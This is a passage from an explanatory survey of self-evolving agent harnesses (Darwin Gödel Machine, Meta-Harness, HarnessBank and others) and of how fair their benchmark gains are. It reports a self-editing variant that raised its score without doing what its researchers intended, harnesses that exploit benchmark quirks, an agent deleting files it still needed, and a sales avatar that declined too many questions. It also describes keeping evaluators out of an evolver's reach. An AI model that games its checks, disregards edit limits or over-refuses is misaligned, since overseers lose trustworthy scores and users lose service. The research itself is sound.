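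FlowEvo also had an advantage in the comparison with AFlow because it kept learning during the test. The 134 tasks were of only six types, so many closely resembled earlier ones. In one run, FlowEvo replayed stored skills on 101 tasks and succeeded on 99 of them. Reusing skills helps an agent with repetitive work, but it doesn't show that FlowEvo finds better designs.

Its lead was smaller in maths, where problems rarely repeat. On MATH-500, it scored 75.9%, compared with 73.6% for the next best method. Some of this gain came from switching to more expensive strategies when an answer failed a check.

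Rankings can also change with who runs the test. In AFlow's own paper, AFlow beat Meta Agent Search by 30 points on MBPP. When Ren and colleagues ran both on a somewhat different selection of MBPP problems, Meta Agent Search scored 68.5% and AFlow 65.5%.

### Do stronger models need elaborate designs?

Agent designs seem to help less when the model is better. The best transferred design brought GPT-3.5 to 69.5% on GSM8K. A few months later, in Zhang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o mini scored 92.7% with a single call, and the design AFlow found scored only 0.8 points higher.

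Ren and colleagues compared FlowEvo with ExpeL, an older method that stores its lessons as text, on three sizes of GPT-4.1. GSM8K left little room for improvement, but that can't fully explain why FlowEvo's lead shrank with larger models. On MATH-500, the lead fell from 8.4 points with the smallest model to 2.1 with the largest, even though the largest still got about a quarter of the problems wrong. On ALFWorld, it fell from 53.2 points to 21.3, which is still large.

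A stronger model may also need a different design. The ARC design with the elaborate critics was the best for GPT-3.5, but with Claude 3.5 Sonnet it scored 38.7%, about the same as the much simpler Self-Refine (39.3%). Another design found by search, with simpler feedback and more rounds of revision, scored 48.3%. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 was bad at judging its own answers and needed the extra critics.

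None of these experiments used a frontier model from 2026. The harness can still greatly improve such a model's results, as it did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3. But that gain probably came from giving the model better access to its earlier reasoning, not from critics or votes.

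## What happens when the search edits the harness's own code?

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber described the Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can rewrite any part of its own code. It makes a change only after proving mathematically that the change is an improvement.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such proofs are impossible in practice. For example, whether a tool for running tests helps a coding agent depends on the model's training and on the tasks. The paper's system, the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), tests each change instead. A coding agent edits its own code, and the new version attempts part of a coding benchmark. Unlike a proof, this doesn't guarantee an improvement, because a change that helps on the sampled tasks may do harm on others.

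The team includes all three researchers who developed Meta Agent Search, in which a fixed meta agent wrote agents for another model to run. In the DGM, the agent that solves the benchmark tasks also edits its own code. Editing an agent is a coding task, so Zhang and colleagues expect an agent that gets better at coding to get better at improving itself too.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine edits itself

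The first agent is deliberately simple. It combines a frozen model with two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. In the experiment on SWE-bench Verified, each round had five steps:

1. The software picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code, the log of a task it failed, and the test results. It proposes one general improvement and writes it up like a request to a software engineer.
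3. The parent carries out the request on its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts 10 benchmark tasks, mainly to check that it still works. If it does, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt another 140.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

Step 5 removes many agents, because only 51% of the new ones could still edit code.

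In step 2, o1's input also includes the benchmark's hidden tests, so the request it writes could in principle reveal the answer to a particular task. Zhang and colleagues read through logs and edits and found no sign of this.

### Why weak agents stay in the archive

The chance of picking agent i as a parent is proportional to

w_i = 1 / (1 + exp(−10(α_i − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n_i)

Here α_i is the share of tasks that the agent solved, and n_i is the number of its children that can still edit code. The first factor favours high scores, and the second favours agents that the search has not yet built on much. With three made-up agents, the rule works out like this:

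| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.100 | 41% |
| B | 30% | 0 | 0.119 | 49% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.024 | 10% |

Agent A has the best score, but it already has four children, so the search is slightly more likely to pick B. Even C has some chance of being picked.

As in Meta Agent Search, a weak agent may still be a good basis for later ones. In the SWE-bench run, the line of agents that led to the final winner twice produced a child that scored below its parent, in rounds 4 and 56. A search that built only on the best agent so far would have abandoned that line.

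### What the Darwin Gödel Machine gained

After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model. The agent could now view a few lines of a file at a time and replace specific text without overwriting the rest. It also made several attempts at each task and used a model to choose the best.

Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, with o3-mini solving the tasks. The success rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 exercises that the search used, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark, a gain about a third smaller. The 50.0% on SWE-bench also comes from tasks that the search used, and there is no matching figure for the rest of that benchmark.

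Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its tasks were solvable, but the benchmark has since lost much of its credibility. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks benchmarks, now rates the benchmark as flawed on its page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). These faults matter less for the DGM's gain than for its final score, because the first and last agents used the same model. But some of the "failures" that o1 diagnosed may have been correct solutions.

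To find out which parts of the method matter, Zhang and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 20.0 | 14.0 |
| Full DGM | 50.0 | 38.0 |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7 | 30.0 |
| First agent writes every edit | 39.0 | 28.0 |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0 | 14.0 |

The variant in the third row imitates SICA, which Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison introduced in *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025). SICA also edits its own code, but it has no comparable way to explore from weaker versions. The variant in the fourth row is closer to Meta Agent Search, because the agent that writes the edits never improves. This variant did well early on and then levelled off. The variant in the last row has no archive, so one bad edit weakens every later agent.

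These differences are large, but the runs didn't have matched budgets. A full DGM run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while runs without the archive or without self-improvement cost about $10,000 each. Part of the extra cost is probably because the full DGM produced more working agents to evaluate, and the better ones cost more to run. Zhang and colleagues also report repeat runs only for the full method, with three runs on Polyglot averaging 40.7% and a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

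The agent that evolved on SWE-bench also worked with other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19.0% of the tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. With o3-mini, the rate rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The evolved agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent that evolved on that benchmark.

The Polyglot agent transferred less well. It scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. On Polyglot, it beat the first agent by only 1.3 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 1.2 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Zhang and colleagues count these results as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but most of the Polyglot gain seems to have been specific to o3-mini.

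### Making the improvement procedure editable

The DGM still has a fixed procedure for deciding what to improve, because o1 always gets the same instructions. It also depends on coding and self-editing using similar skills, since an agent that got better at writing poetry would not necessarily get better at changing its own code.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems by putting the task agent and the meta agent into a single program. The meta agent can edit all of it, including the code and instructions that tell it how to make edits. At first, it gets only the location of the code and earlier results, the number of rounds left, and permission to change any part of the code. During the runs, meta agents added features such as lasting memory and performance tracking.

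The new system's gains on Polyglot were similar to those of the DGM, although it was not designed for coding. It did better than the original DGM at reviewing research papers and at designing reward functions for robots.

A better task agent alone could explain the higher scores on these tasks. So Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had evolved on the paper and robotics tasks and had them improve agents for the new task of grading solutions to olympiad maths problems. The hyperagents were good at producing better agents there too, and nearly all of the benefit came from the transferred meta agent. This is fairly direct evidence that the improvement procedure had improved.

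Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their results aren't evidence of runaway self-improvement. They kept the models, tasks and evaluations fixed. In the main experiments they also fixed the rule for picking parents, though they report some preliminary work on letting the system edit it.

### Giving the evolver the whole history

The DGM's diagnosis step looks at one failed task of one agent. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) think this is too little, because a decision about what an agent stores in its memory may not cause trouble until many steps later. Their method lets the evolver read the full record of every earlier version.

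The evolver is the coding agent Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6. It doesn't change its own harness but writes harnesses for another frozen model:

1. Every candidate harness has a folder with its source code, its scores, and the raw traces of its runs.
2. The evolver searches these folders with ordinary commands for finding and displaying text. It decides for itself which files to read.
3. It writes one or more new harnesses, each a single Python program.
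4. A short test checks that the new code runs. A separate program then evaluates it on the search tasks and saves the results in a new folder.

The evolver can revise any earlier candidate, combine several, or start again. It follows no formula for choosing a parent. A typical run evaluates about 60 harnesses in 20 rounds and takes a few hours.

The folders soon hold far more text than a model can read at once. Lee and colleagues estimate that a single evaluation can produce 10 million tokens, compared with about 8,000 in the largest GEPA experiment. In their run on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the evolver read a median of 82 files per round, about half of them source code and half traces.

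### What Meta-Harness found

The first test was text classification with GPT-OSS-120B. The agent sees labelled examples one at a time, updates its memory, and then labels new cases. These are the scores on held-out cases for predicting the ingredients of a chemical reaction, diseases from symptoms, and criminal charges:

| Harness | Chemistry | Symptoms | Law | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 12.0 | 63.2 | 7.0 | 27.4 |
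| All examples in the prompt | 15.0 | 78.3 | 29.0 | 40.8 |
| MCE | 14.0 | 83.0 | 23.0 | 40.0 |
| ACE | 16.0 | 77.8 | 29.0 | 40.9 |
| Meta-Harness | 14.0 | 86.8 | 45.0 | 48.6 |

Most of the 7.7-point lead over ACE comes from the law cases, which have 215 possible charges. The winning harness lists all the labels, shows the most relevant example of each, and then puts very similar examples with different labels side by side. This seems well suited to a long list of easily confused charges. On nine other classification datasets that were not used in the search, the lead over ACE was 2.9 points (73.1% against 70.2%).

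The second test was olympiad-level maths, where the harness could look up similar problems in a collection of more than 500,000 solved ones. The evolved harness sorts problems into four types and uses different search rules for each. Averaged over five models, its accuracy on 200 new problems was 4.7 points higher than with no lookup. An ordinary keyword search gained 3.4 points and a search using embeddings gained 4.0, so the separate rules added little.

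Lee and colleagues call all five models "held-out", but they used one of them, GPT-OSS-20B, to choose the harness. This probably didn't inflate the average, because that model gained only 3.0 points.

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search started from two strong human-written harnesses, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA. With Opus 4.6, the resulting harness scored 76.4%, compared with 74.7% for Terminus-KIRA. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, it scored 37.6%, compared with 35.5% for the next best agent on the leaderboard. The search used the same 89 tasks as the final score, so these aren't held-out results, and the lead with Opus amounts to one or two tasks. Lee and colleagues defend this as normal practice for such a small and expensive benchmark. They also checked the code for text copied from particular tasks.

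The main change was about 80 lines of code that run before the model's first step. The code lists the files, programming languages and other software on the computer and puts this list in the prompt, so the agent doesn't have to use its first few steps to find out what is there. Results improved on seven tasks, mostly ones that needed specialised software.

### What the raw traces added

Lee and colleagues also tested how much the evolver needs to see. They ran the search on text classification with three levels of access:

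| What the evolver could read | Median candidate | Best candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Code and scores | 34.6 | 41.3 |
| Code, scores and written summaries | 34.9 | 38.7 |
| Code, scores and raw traces | 50.0 | 56.7 |

The median candidate from the search with raw traces beat the best candidate from either of the other searches. The summaries added essentially nothing. A summary includes only details chosen in advance as important, so it may leave out the cause of a failure.

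The log of the Terminal-Bench run partly shows how the evolver used the extra information. Its first two candidates each combined a bug fix with a new prompt, and they scored 5.6 and 6.7 points below the starting harness. The evolver identified the new prompt as common to both. The prompt's instruction to clean up had led the agent to delete files it still needed. When the evolver tested the bug fixes with the old prompt, the loss shrank to 1.1 points. Three more changes to the prompt and control flow also lowered the score. In round 7, the evolver left those parts of the harness unchanged and added the list of installed software.

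One run can't show that the evolver's explanations were right, since a change of 1.1 points is one task out of 89. But an evolver given only the latest candidate could not have made the comparison.

On text classification, Meta-Harness also outperformed other search methods with the same evolver and the same number of harness evaluations. Its best candidate scored 56.7% on the search tasks, compared with 45.6% for the next best method. Independent attempts with no search strategy reached 44.2%, above GEPA's 40.2%, which fits El and colleagues' finding that repeated fresh attempts are hard to beat. The budgets were equal only in evaluations, though, because an evolver that reads dozens of files per round uses many more tokens.

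*Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a method that other researchers have since tested, presents the harness as separate editable parts and requires the evolver to predict how each edit will change the agent's behaviour. It then checks each edit against its prediction. For the online shop, the evolver might predict that an edit will stop the agent from rejecting returns within thirty days of delivery. If the score rose but those rejections continued, the gain probably came from something else.

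### What a code edit can fix, and how it can fail

Changing the prompt can't fix some failures. *HarnessBank* describes one in the model Qwen3.6-27B, which often used up its whole reasoning allowance and returned an empty reply. The prompt optimizer GEPA ran for 47 rounds on a code-writing benchmark without finding a prompt that beat the original. HarnessBank's evolver instead wrote control code that turns off the model's reasoning only after such a failure. On held-out tasks, the evolved harness raised the success rate from 58.1% to 71.8%.

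Code edits can also fail without anyone noticing, because new code may never run. HarnessBank therefore makes each edit send a signal when it activates, and rejects edits that never do. It also accepts a candidate only if it outperforms its parent by a statistically significant margin. In one experiment without the significance test, two edits with no real effect entered the pool of good harnesses, and one of them had never run.

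The DGM has no such test. When HarnessBank reran the DGM on the same code-writing benchmark, the DGM chose an agent that had scored 73.3% on 15 tasks, but that agent scored only 53.3% when run again. On a maths benchmark, the DGM's chosen agent scored 1.1 points lower than the original, while on AppWorld it scored a significant 10.7 points higher.

The comparison in this rerun was somewhat uneven, because the DGM and GEPA used Qwen to write their changes, while HarnessBank usually uses Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model.

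### Which parts must stay out of reach

An agent that can edit code might also change the code that scores it. Zhang and colleagues report a DGM variant that raised its score without doing what they wanted. HarnessBank divides the harness H into two parts that don't overlap:

H = K ∪ X, with K ∩ X = ∅

K is the kernel, which the evolver can't change, and X is the mutable surface, which it can. Besides the evaluation code, the kernel may hold three other kinds of code:

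- The records of earlier results, which every comparison depends on.
- The evolution procedure, including the gate. An evolver that could loosen the gate could get any edit accepted.
- The code that connects the agent to its model and tools, since a mistake there can stop it from working at all.

In the online shop, the kernel would contain the saved scores, the rule for accepting edits, and the program that compares the agent's decisions with those of the staff. The mutable surface would include the returns prompt and the order-lookup tool.

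Other systems draw similar boundaries. The DGM keeps its archive, parent selection and evaluation outside the code that the agent edits. It also runs each agent in an isolated sandbox with a time limit. In Meta-Harness, a separate program does the scoring, and written instructions specify which files the evolver may change. Instructions are weaker protection than a technical barrier because a model can disregard them.

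The kernel's stated purpose in HarnessBank is to keep comparisons between harnesses valid. That purpose doesn't require protecting a limit on refund size, so the shop's developers would have to decide to put the limit in the kernel.

### When a developer approves every change

TaoLive's digital avatar is a computer-generated presenter that answers viewers' questions during live sales broadcasts on Taobao. Its replies go out to everyone watching, and the sales rules change often. *Training Agents to Evolve with Their Harness* describes a loop that keeps people in control of the edits. A model groups the failures and suggests causes and changes. A developer accepts, alters or rejects the plan, and the model helps make the approved edits. The developer then runs the evaluation, checks what has got worse, and decides whether to keep the new version, restore an old one, continue or stop. The avatar's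 developers made four rounds of edits and discarded the last two.

These were the edits in the four rounds, with scores on the same 482 development cases each time:

| Version | Main changes | Accuracy | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | – | 82.40 | 87.16 |
| Round 1 | A tool for declining to answer, and stricter general rules | 92.13 | 84.16 |
| Round 2 | Seven exceptions that the agent checks before declining | 92.55 | 92.75 |
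| Round 3 | More rules about facts, tools and rare cases | 91.51 | 90.89 |
| Round 4 | Looser versions of several rules | 91.51 | 89.96 |

The first round made the avatar more accurate, but it also declined too many questions. The exceptions in round 2 corrected this. After that, the 36 remaining accuracy errors fell into 16 categories, so there was no common cause left to fix. The extra rules in round 3 interfered with existing skills and checks, and loosening some of those rules in round 4 didn't undo the damage.

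The drop in accuracy after round 2 is only five replies and could be chance. Effectiveness fell more, dropping nearly three points by round 4. The developers used these 482 cases to decide what to edit, so the round 2 scores are probably somewhat too high.

A later set of edits was meant to make replies sound more natural. The developers measured these more carefully, using 500 cases from real broadcasts to guide the changes and 1,000 others to test them. The edits reduced errors by 51.7% for a model trained on many variations of the harness, but by only 18.1% for one trained on a single version. The second model had adapted so closely to its old harness that it sometimes failed to follow the new instructions.

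The developers also revised their evaluator, which HarnessBank's kernel would normally forbid during a search. The evaluator is an automated judge with its own harness, and they edited that harness to bring the judge closer to human labels. Over several rounds, its agreement with those labels on accuracy rose from 81.5% to 90.5%. Because the edits aimed to match human judgement and not to raise the avatar's score, they had no built-in tendency to make the test easier.

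In a live trial with almost two million visitors, visitors opened 0.91% more product pages per person with the new system than with the old one. The trial compared whole systems, including a newly trained model, so it doesn't show how much the harness edits contributed.

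## Do the gains survive a fair comparison?

TaoLive's live trial changed the model and the harness together, so it couldn't show what the harness edits were worth. But a higher score is hard to interpret even when the model stays fixed. Suppose the online shop's returns agent handles 70% of requests correctly before evolution and 80% afterwards. The extra ten points could come from any of these sources, or from a mixture:

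| Source of the gain | What happened in the shop | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| More attempts | The new harness answers each request three times and takes a vote | Give the old harness as many model calls |
| Selection | Of 20 candidate harnesses, the winner was lucky on the test requests | Run the winner on held-out requests |
| Added text | Any extra note makes the model a little more careful | Add a note that contains no advice |
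| Lessons from traces | The evolver noticed that the thirty days run from delivery | Repeat the search with the traces hidden |

Self-evolution is supposed to work through the last of these. More attempts and extra text can also help, but a developer can get them without an evolver. Ren and colleagues therefore ask researchers to state what feedback an agent received, what budget it had, and what it carried over between tasks.

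### Five harnesses or five attempts

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, compared evolution with simply trying again. They used Terminal-Bench 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 command-line tasks in version 2.0. Each of four methods could run the agent five times per task:

- Parallel sampling makes five separate attempts with the starting harness, which gives the model a command line and nothing else.
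- Sequential refinement keeps the same harness, but each attempt builds on a summary of the one before.
- Harness evolution runs all the tasks once, revises one shared harness, and repeats. The method is Agentic Harness Engineering, without the component that looks up other people's harnesses for the benchmark.
- Harness scaling revises the harness separately for each task.

These are averages over two runs each of Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 mini. In the last two columns, the methods could see whether an attempt had passed the benchmark's own tests.

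| Method | No tests | Tests, pass@1 | Tests, pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 68.2 | 67.6 | – |
| Parallel sampling | 72.3 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 69.3 | 76.9 | 87.1 |
| Harness evolution | 67.4 | 69.7 | 79.0 |
| Harness scaling | 71.8 | 75.5 | 85.6 |

The scores of 69.7 for evolution and 82.0 for parallel sampling aren't directly comparable, because they measure different things. Parallel sampling makes five attempts at each task, and the task counts as solved if any of them passes the tests. This is called oracle selection, because the selector already knows which answers are right. Parallel sampling doesn't change the harness, so a single attempt still succeeds about 68% of the time. Evolution uses the tests to choose a harness, but its 69.7 doesn't include a choice among attempts.

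When both methods are scored on the best of five attempts, the gap shrinks from 12.3 points to 3.0. The remaining gap comes entirely from GPT-5.4 mini. Averaged over the two larger models, both methods solve about 86% of the tasks. Evolution did not beat repeated attempts, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but the 12.3-point gap overstates how far behind it was.

Whether oracle selection is realistic depends on the user. A programmer with good tests can run an agent five times and keep the version that passes. The shop can't do this with refunds, because nobody knows the right decision until someone has worked it out. Its case is closer to the "no tests" column, where the model had to choose among its own attempts. Parallel sampling still gained 4.1 points there, but evolution lost 0.8 points on average and 5.6 with GPT-5.4. This was probably because the evolver couldn't reliably tell which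 runs had failed.

### Does the harness work on the next task?

Matching the budget on 89 tasks is also slightly unfair to evolution, because it ignores reuse. Evolution needs its extra runs only once, since the evolved harness can be reused on future tasks, while parallel sampling needs extra runs on every task. Running 89 tasks five times takes 445 runs. If the evolved harness then needs one run per task and parallel sampling needs five, evolution uses fewer runs in total after about 110 new tasks.

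This helps only if the harness works on new tasks. Wang and colleagues evolved a harness on 45 of the tasks, chose the best version using 10 others, and ran it on the remaining 34. Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 stayed the same, and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4. The average was 63.2% both before and after evolution. Doubling the number of rounds with Opus didn't help either.

They attribute this to overfitting, in which the harness learns shortcuts for particular tasks, but their description of the edits doesn't fit this very well. When the evolver revised a harness for a single task, it wrote down specific facts, such as which version of a program to install. But the shared harness mostly acquired general rules, such as producing a result early, copying fragile files before changing them, and checking requirements before finishing. A strong model may already do most of this, as Opus did in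 the earlier Terminal-Bench experiments on prompts and memory.

The experiment could also have missed a modest gain. With 34 tasks run twice each, one extra success changes a model's score by about 1.5 points, and ten validation tasks are very few for choosing a harness. Wang and colleagues add that Terminal-Bench may be a poor place to look for gains, since a command line and a basic prompt are enough for most of the tasks these models can solve.

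### When the held-out tasks share the shortcut

Held-out tasks expose a lucky choice of harness, but they don't expose a trick that works throughout the benchmark. Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, search evolved harnesses for such tricks. An AI agent audits the code and prompts, a person reviews its findings, and the agent then disables whatever exploits a quirk of the benchmark. The starting harness also gets a second run with as much computation as the evolved one uses. The gain then splits into three parts:

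O = S(evolved) − S(evolved, shortcuts disabled)

T = S(start, extra computation) − S(start)

G = S(evolved, shortcuts disabled) − S(start, extra computation)

S is the score on the tasks that the search used. O is the part due to overfitting, T is the part that more computation would have achieved anyway, and G is the rest.

Ding and colleagues applied this to Meta-Harness, SkillOpt and Agentic Harness Engineering in 25 combinations of method, model and benchmark. In the 21 with a statistically significant gain, overfitting accounted for an average of 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. The remaining 32% is an upper limit on general improvement, because the audit can miss shortcuts.

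One of the shortcuts is the recurring answer option that Jin and colleagues noticed in LiveMathematicianBench. It was the correct answer to 21 of the 35 questions in the search, and all three methods found it. When SkillOpt wrote a skill for Qwen3.5-4B, overfitting accounted for 88% of a 45.7-point gain. The shortcut probably also contributed to SkillOpt's large lead over human-written skills on this benchmark, although that lead was measured on a different model. Testing on held-out questions wouldn't have revealed the problem, because 53 of the 124 contain the same option.

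The most extreme case is on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks. Meta-Harness used Claude Opus 4.8 to write a 503-line program for Qwen3.5-0.8B that matches the wording of each task, looks up where such objects are usually found, and follows a fixed recipe. Success rose from 0% to 100%, but the program never calls Qwen. It also did nearly perfectly on held-out tasks, including types that the search had never used, though Claude probably knew the benchmark already. The program is a good way to solve ALFWorld, but its success doesn't show whether Qwen can learn from experience.

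SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs, gave the clearest sign of gains that survive a fair comparison, with at least 54% of every significant gain remaining after the audit. But two of the four models that Meta-Harness improved on the tasks used to search for a harness did worse on held-out tasks than they had with the starting harness. Choosing the harness with separate validation tasks raised held-out SWE-bench scores by 8.5 points on average. Across all 16 Meta-Harness settings, this step helped in 10 and hurt in 6.

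### Changing the harness during one game

Wang and colleagues suspected that harness changes would matter more on tasks that are unfamiliar, hard for the model, and rich in feedback. They tested this on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3. The starting point was VISTA, a harness that people had designed for these games, with its memory turned off. Each agent had up to 2,000 actions per game:

| What the agent can change during a game | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
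|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Notes, skills, tools and control code | 77.5 | 38.2 |

Most of the activity involved tools. Opus wrote about 11 small programs per game and ran them 132 times, for example to compare two screens. In a game that required recognising matching symbols, GPT-5.6 Terra cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions with notes alone. When it could write tools, it wrote one to match the symbols and cleared all six levels in 256 actions.

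The score for each level depends on how many actions the agent needs, compared with a person:

(human actions / agent actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets only a quarter of a point, so efficiency has a large effect on the score. With full control of its harness, Opus completed 38% more levels per game (6.2 instead of 4.5), while its score rose by 79%. The budget counts only actions in the game, not writing or running tools, so the comparison controls for actions but not tokens.

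These gains also depend on how hard the games are for the model. Wang and colleagues deliberately chose models that could make some progress but not finish most games. VISTA's developers report perfect scores on all 25 games with the newer Claude Opus 5, so evolution cannot raise those scores further.

The benefit was smaller on five longer games and simulations from the benchmark EdgeBench, where each agent had 12 hours. Periodic harness changes raised the average score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4. With these changes, GPT-5.4 scored slightly lower on two of the five.

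This is consistent with the flat result on Terminal-Bench. Each ARC game started from the same harness, and the changes only had to help with that game. An agent needs this kind of adaptation when it faces one long, unfamiliar task, but the shop handles thousands of short requests and needs a harness that already works when the next customer writes in.

### How much comes from reading the traces?

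A harness can improve on new tasks even if the traces contributed little. The model writing the guidance may have been able to produce useful advice without them, and trying several versions may have been enough to find a good one. Mitra and Saluja tested this with the small model Qwen3.5-9B on retail customer service. A larger model wrote short lessons for it, tried them on validation cases, and kept those that raised the score. In the control, the larger model followed the same procedure with the same limits and scores, but received a fixed sentence in place of each trace.

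They then tested the notes on 2,997 new decisions, such as whether to change an address or ask the customer first:

| Notes | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (standard harness) | 70.3 |
| Written without traces | 76.8 |
| Written with traces | 80.9 |

Of the full 10.5-point gain, 6.5 points came without any traces. Reading the agent's mistakes added the other 4.0 points (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 5.7). Before the experiment, Mitra and Saluja set 5 points as the smallest gain they would consider worthwhile.

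This split probably understates what traces can do elsewhere, because the instructions given to the writers already stated the agent's rules. The control's entire gain came on one of the three kinds of decision, and the control had been given the rule for that kind. The experiment therefore measures how well a writer can phrase a known rule for a small model. By contrast, in the shop's first round of evolution, nobody had told the evolver that the agent was counting from the wrong date, and it could hardly have guessed this without the traces.

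The gain also disappeared in full conversations. Over 114 tasks with four trials each, the standard harness succeeded in 82.9% of trials and the agent with lessons in 81.6%. The interval for the difference runs from −5.9 to +3.3 points, so a small benefit is still possible. The lessons did stop the agent from changing the items in an order before changing the address, but it had made this mistake in only 6 of 456 conversations, so fixing it couldn't raise the score by much.

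Mitra and Saluja also tested the effect of adding text on BFCL, a benchmark of tool use. The score rose by 4.5 points with a note saying only that the model could call the functions provided and should handle each request as it came. Eight lessons from traces raised the score by 0.5 points. The best lesson from a search without traces lowered it by 0.3 points, although it had appeared to add 4.9 points on the tasks used to select it.

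The comparison with the neutral note was exploratory, and BFCL turned out to be a poor measuring instrument. A blind audit found clear defects in 146 of the 240 test items, nearly always because the scorer would reject a correct response. On the sound items, the neutral note's gain was 3.4 points and could be zero. Such a scorer could also hide a real benefit from lessons, although on the sound items the agents with lessons actually scored about 6 points below the standard harness. (That difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.)

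### Repairing a failure without learning from it

Even a correct lesson may help only with the task it came from. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, studied this under deliberately harsh conditions. The agent starts with no stored experience and learns only from its failures:

S_t = S_(t−1) if the agent succeeds on task t

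S_t = U(S_(t−1), τ_t) if it fails

S_t is what the agent has stored after task t, τ_t is the trace, and U is the method that updates the store. A program outside the agent checks each result and determines whether the store is updated. Neither the agent nor the updating model sees the verdict, the score or the right answer. The experiment uses tasks that the same model had already failed three times, so that failures are common.

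They tested ReasoningBank, SkillOpt and Evo-Harness, which compiles failures into general and topic-specific guidance. After each update, the agent retried the tasks that the update was based on. It also periodically attempted a fixed set of held-out tasks.

On WebArena, agents using ReasoningBank solved 3.5% to 15.4% of the tasks they had failed earlier when they retried them, but most finished no better on held-out tasks than they had started. For example, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 11.1% of its failed tasks on the forum site, while its held-out success fell from 55.6% to 48.1%. That drop is only two tasks out of 27, so the individual figures are uncertain. Some of the successful retries may also be luck. An agent that solves a task one time in ten has a 66% chance of failing it four times in a row and appearing unable to do it.

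The same pattern appeared with other methods and models, which makes chance a less likely explanation. A longer run of 800 ALFWorld tasks brought no sustained gain either. There were exceptions. For example, SkillOpt raised Qwen3.5-27B's held-out score on the shopping benchmark WebShop from 21.6 to 32.2.

To find out what went wrong, annotators compared the traces with the lessons that the agents drew from them. They found four kinds of error, and one update could contain several:

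| Error | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating a harmful step as a success | Praising a search that used up all the steps | 28–44% | 20–32% |
| Blaming the wrong cause | Overlooking that the agent was on the wrong category page | 31–53% | 25–39% |
| Overstating a lesson | "Go back before a new search" becomes "always go back" | 24–35% | 20–26% |
| Giving harmful advice | Giving up after three failed explanations, although repairs remain | 33–43% | 23–27% |

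The ranges cover different benchmarks and, for Qwen, different methods. In one ALFWorld run, the agent had to look at a statue under a desk lamp. It searched ten drawers before finding the statue on the first shelf, left it there, and ran out of steps while looking for the lamp. ReasoningBank then stored the thorough search as a good strategy, with advice for future agents to finish one type of container before trying another.

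Zhao and colleagues repeated the tests with only the lessons that people had verified as correct, in five combinations of model, method and benchmark. In four of them, the agent still did no better on held-out tasks than with no lessons. Many of the correct lessons were too closely tied to the steps of the original task.

With Qwen3.5-27B, learning only from successful runs produced much larger gains on held-out tasks than learning only from failures. Showing the agent the verifier's feedback on its failures also helped less than learning from successes, as did giving it ten extra turns to investigate each failure. A successful trace contains a whole sequence of steps that works, while a failed one may only show where the agent went wrong.

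But the two groups also learned from different tasks. The successes came from tasks the model had solved three times out of three, and the failures from tasks it had never solved. Lessons from very hard tasks may be difficult to use even when the agent succeeds at them. In Ouyang and colleagues' original test of ReasoningBank, successes and failures together worked better than successes alone, so failures may be worth keeping when the agent also has successes to learn from.

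### Who should write the updates, and who benefits?

If agents misread their traces this often, a stronger evolver seems the obvious remedy. GPT-5.6 Sol did make fewer of these errors than Qwen. But when Lin and colleagues tried seven models as the evolver, the choice made surprisingly little difference to the final scores. These are the gains in percentage points, averaged over three agents:

| Benchmark | Least helpful evolver | Most helpful evolver |
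|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | GPT-OSS-120B, 5.9 | Qwen3-235B, 8.2 |
| MCP-Atlas (tool use) | Qwen3-235B, 0.6 | Claude Opus 4.6, 3.6 |
| SkillsBench | Qwen3-32B, 0.7 | Qwen3.5-9B, 3.8 |

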